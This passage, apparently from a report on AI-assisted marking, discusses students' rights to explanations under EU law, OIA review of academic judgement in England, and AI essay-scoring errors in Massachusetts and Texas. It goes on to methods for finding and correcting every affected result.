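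It's not clear whether students can already use this right. *Article 86* was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* doesn't list it among the postponed provisions. But the timeline does list the rules that define which education systems are high-risk as postponed, so it's hard to see how the right could work fully before December 2027. An institution that can already explain its decisions has little reason to wait until then.

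The GDPR has its own right to an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She wanted to know how the assessment worked, and in February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled (C-203/22) that she was entitled to a description of the procedure and principles "actually applied", clear enough to show which of her data had been used and how. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says that handing over an algorithm isn't enough, but that explaining how different data would have changed the result could help. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

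According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the ruling also requires Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the result it reported and the one it used. A university would similarly need to explain why it told a student the model proposed 12 points if the log shows 9.

The Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025) notes that this GDPR right concerns decisions that are solely automated and have significant effects. If Dr Reyes really decided the mark, it may not apply, but Article 86 could. If her university almost always follows the model's score, the score itself may count as an automated decision under the SCHUFA ruling.

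A good explanation of an essay score might be: "The model could not read page 5 and proposed 3 points for evidence. Dr Reyes read the page and gave 5." If nobody had read page 5, the institution could score the complete essay again and tell the student what difference the page made. The institution shouldn't ask the model months later why it proposed 3 points, since the answer may not be the real reason.

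Students also need a review by someone who hasn't seen the AI draft, because an explanation alone doesn't correct a wrong decision. The reviewer should first mark the work using only the rubric, then read the student's complaint, and look at the draft and the original mark last. The reviewer should read the complaint only after marking because it may quote a number from the draft, which could influence the new mark as easily as seeing that number on the screen. The reviewer also needs the authority to change the result.

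### Academic judgement in England and Wales

Students in England and Wales can take a complaint to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, but under the Higher Education Act 2004 it can't review a complaint "to the extent that it relates to matters of academic judgment".

The OIA's *Complaints we can and cannot review (Rule 4 and Rule 5)* defines academic judgement as judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential, so not every decision an academic makes counts. Marks, degree classes and the quality of feedback normally do. The OIA can still look at the facts, at whether the procedure was fair and the university followed it, and at evidence of bias. It can't take complaints from rejected applicants, so they depend much more on the university's own review.

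Jim Dickinson, an editor at the higher-education site Wonkhe, argues in *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (October 2026) that AI marking could weaken this protection for universities. He says that students can't dispute an expert's view of their work, but they can dispute whether an expert ever formed one. Who or what decided a mark is a question of fact, which the OIA can investigate. He adds that an AI first draft saves time only if the academic doesn't redo the thinking, in which case the mark is no longer the academic's judgement.

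The first part of this argument is convincing because it follows from the OIA's distinction. The second is slightly overstated. A lecturer could read and mark the whole essay and still save time by using the model to draft her comments. She could also read an essay, form her own judgement and agree with the proposed mark, although it would be difficult to prove that she had done so.

In a 2025 case before the OIA, an MBA student complained that the feedback on their dissertation was too generic to be useful, and said that a detection tool had found the feedback to be partly AI-generated. The university replied that it hadn't used AI and that its markers worked from a template. According to the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), the university could reasonably give more weight to the marker's account than to the detector's result, which might be unreliable. Two people had marked the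 dissertation, and an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment. The OIA treated the complaint about the feedback's quality as a challenge to academic judgement and rejected the student's case.

If AI had been an official part of the marking, the marker would have had to explain how they used it, and the OIA could have compared that account with the log. The log would support the university if the marker had entered a first score before the draft appeared, with a reason that referred to the student's work, but it would support the student if the marker had approved the draft after 20 seconds.

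Dickinson's argument is still largely untested. The OIA's *Casework note* reports that the OIA has received few complaints about AI, almost all from students accused of misconduct. If a complaint about marking succeeded, the OIA would probably ask the university to have an expert mark the work rather than choose a new mark itself, because choosing a mark requires academic judgement.

### Wrong essay scores in Massachusetts

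In 2025, AI wrongly scored about 1,400 essays in the MCAS, the Massachusetts state tests. An elementary school teacher in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some scores didn't match her students' essays. A district official looked at three of them and thought that two were off by one or two points and that the third, which had received 0 out of 7, deserved a 6. The state education department blamed a temporary technical problem, and the testing company had the affected essays rescored, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025).

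The errors affected about 0.2% of the 750,000 essays, in 145 districts. The article gives an average of one or two students per district, but 1,400 divided by 145 is nearly ten.

People also score 10% of the essays as a check. If those 75,000 essays were a random sample, they would have included about 140 of the wrong scores. According to the published account, however, a teacher discovered the errors. Perhaps the check happened before the fault occurred, or the errors went unnoticed among ordinary disagreements between the AI and the human scorers. The errors would hardly have changed an average. Sending every essay with a gap of four or more points between the two scores to another person would have been much more likely to catch the essay with a 0.

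Massachusetts had one useful safeguard. It sends preliminary results to districts and gives them time to report problems, usually before families get the full reports in the autumn. People who know the students can therefore spot an implausible score before it becomes final, but this depends on a teacher having time to reread the essays in July.

### The dispute over automated scoring in Texas

Texas introduced automated scoring of written answers in its STAAR state tests in December 2023. The 2024 tests produced about 15.8 million written answers, and state law requires results within 21 days. Scoring every answer by hand would have cost an estimated $15 million to $20 million more. The computer scored about three quarters of the answers and people scored the rest, according to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals' *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025).

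Some school districts distrusted the results. The television station WFAA reported that in Dallas, the share of fifth-graders who got a zero on the long written answer rose from 25% to 49% after the change. The superintendent said that nothing else had changed except the scoring method, but the state's experts saw a real decline in achievement.

Districts can pay for a person to rescore a test. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) gives these figures from July 2025:

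| Tests sent for rescoring | Number | Score went up |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | more than 4,600 | about 43% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% |
| Dallas third-graders, 2025 | about 450 | 85% |
| Texas, 2025 so far | about 21,600 | more than a quarter |

These percentages don't measure how often the computer was wrong. Districts choose tests to rescore because the scores look too low, and rescoring can't lower a score. Suppose two careful people would disagree on 40% of essays, and each is equally likely to give the higher score. Rescoring a random sample would then raise 20% of scores, even if nobody had made a serious mistake. The share would be higher in a sample of scores that looked too low.

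The state prefers to point out that only about 6,200 of more than 3 million tests had their scores raised. That fraction isn't an error rate either, because nobody rescored most of the other tests.

The third-grade results are harder to dismiss. In nearly 40% of the Dallas cases, the score rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale, a lot for ordinary disagreement. To find the cause, the state could have people re-mark a random sample of third-grade essays without seeing the earlier scores. They would need to be free to give lower marks as well as higher ones. The same method would show whether people also give a zero to about half of the fifth-grade essays.

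The districts sued but lost on appeal in July 2025. The judges wrote that rescoring can show whether the computer and a person agree, but not necessarily which of them is right. The state's experts had testified that the scoring was valid, and the districts had offered no expert testimony against it. The court decided that the education commissioner hadn't exceeded his legal powers. That ruling doesn't mean that every score was right, or that the districts' concerns about particular grades were wrong. One judge would have let the districts request more data before the court dismissed the case.

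At one Dallas high school, rescoring raised 22 of 59 scores, and seven students went from failing to passing. Some of them no longer had to take remedial English. Rescoring costs $50 if the score stays the same, and the principal doubted that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, would risk the fee. Their children got a second reading because the district paid for it. A university that charges for review would likewise correct more errors for students who can afford the fee.

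### Finding every affected case

When a complaint reveals a fault, the same fault has probably affected other students who don't know about it. The institution should look for the cause and correct every result it affected, whether or not the student complained.

Texas did this on a large scale in 2026, for answers that its automated scoring engine hadn't marked. Experts reviewed short typed answers that didn't fit the original scoring rules, such as "ferst" for "first". They reviewed more than 1.6 million exams, and about 27,200 students (1.7%) gained points while nobody lost any, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). The state then updated the affected school ratings without waiting for an appeal.

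For an AI-drafted assessment, the search for similar errors starts with the decision record of the first wrong case. Suppose an exam board has marked 40,000 essays, and one good essay received a 0. The record shows that the model received an empty file because the scanning software had failed on pages in landscape format. Staff search the log for other empty or nearly empty inputs and find 260. They realise that the software may also have lost single pages, so they compare the length of each text with the number of pages the student submitted. This adds 900 doubtful cases. People re-mark all 1,160 essays without seeing the old drafts or marks.

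That leaves 38,840 essays, and the board needs to know whether it has missed any. If a share $p$ of them is affected, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If staff check 300 of the remaining essays and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. But 1% of 38,840 is almost 390 students. In Massachusetts, where about 0.2% of the essays were scored wrongly, a sample would have needed roughly 1,600 essays for a 95% chance of including at least one wrong score. So if software can test every case for the cause of the errors, it should do so, and the sample should only be an additional check.

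Sometimes wrong marks have no technical cause to search for. If the model has consistently undervalued essays with an unusual but valid argument, staff could have people re-mark every answer to the question. They could also start with the lowest marks, but that would miss a student who got 12 points and deserved 18.

Re-marking will also reveal marks that are too high. Texas never lowers a score after review, which is fair to students who have relied on their results. A strict version of this rule is unsuitable where a pass certifies that someone can work safely, as in nursing. In such cases, the institution may have to ask the student to retake the test.

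Staff must also apply a corrected mark to every decision that depended on the old one. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that the first school ratings in 2025 for Arlington, Texas, left out 4,370 rescoring requests, which the district said it had submitted on time. It also reported that six of the district's schools later gained a letter grade on appeal because of the omitted corrections. At a university, the old mark may have affected a scholarship, a course placement or the decision that a student must repeat the year. Staff should trace these decisions and tell the student which ones they are reconsidering.

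Correcting a score doesn't undo all the harm, because a student may already have missed her graduation or decided not to apply for a job. Bowman (2000), in *Minn. Extends Testing Contract Despite Scoring Mistakes*, reported that a testing company in Minnesota had given more than 47,000 students wrong mathematics scores. It told 7,930 of them that they had failed when they had passed, and 54 seniors were wrongly refused diplomas. If a corrected mark would have won a student a scholarship or a university place, the institution should offer her an additional one where it can, rather than take one from a student who already has it.
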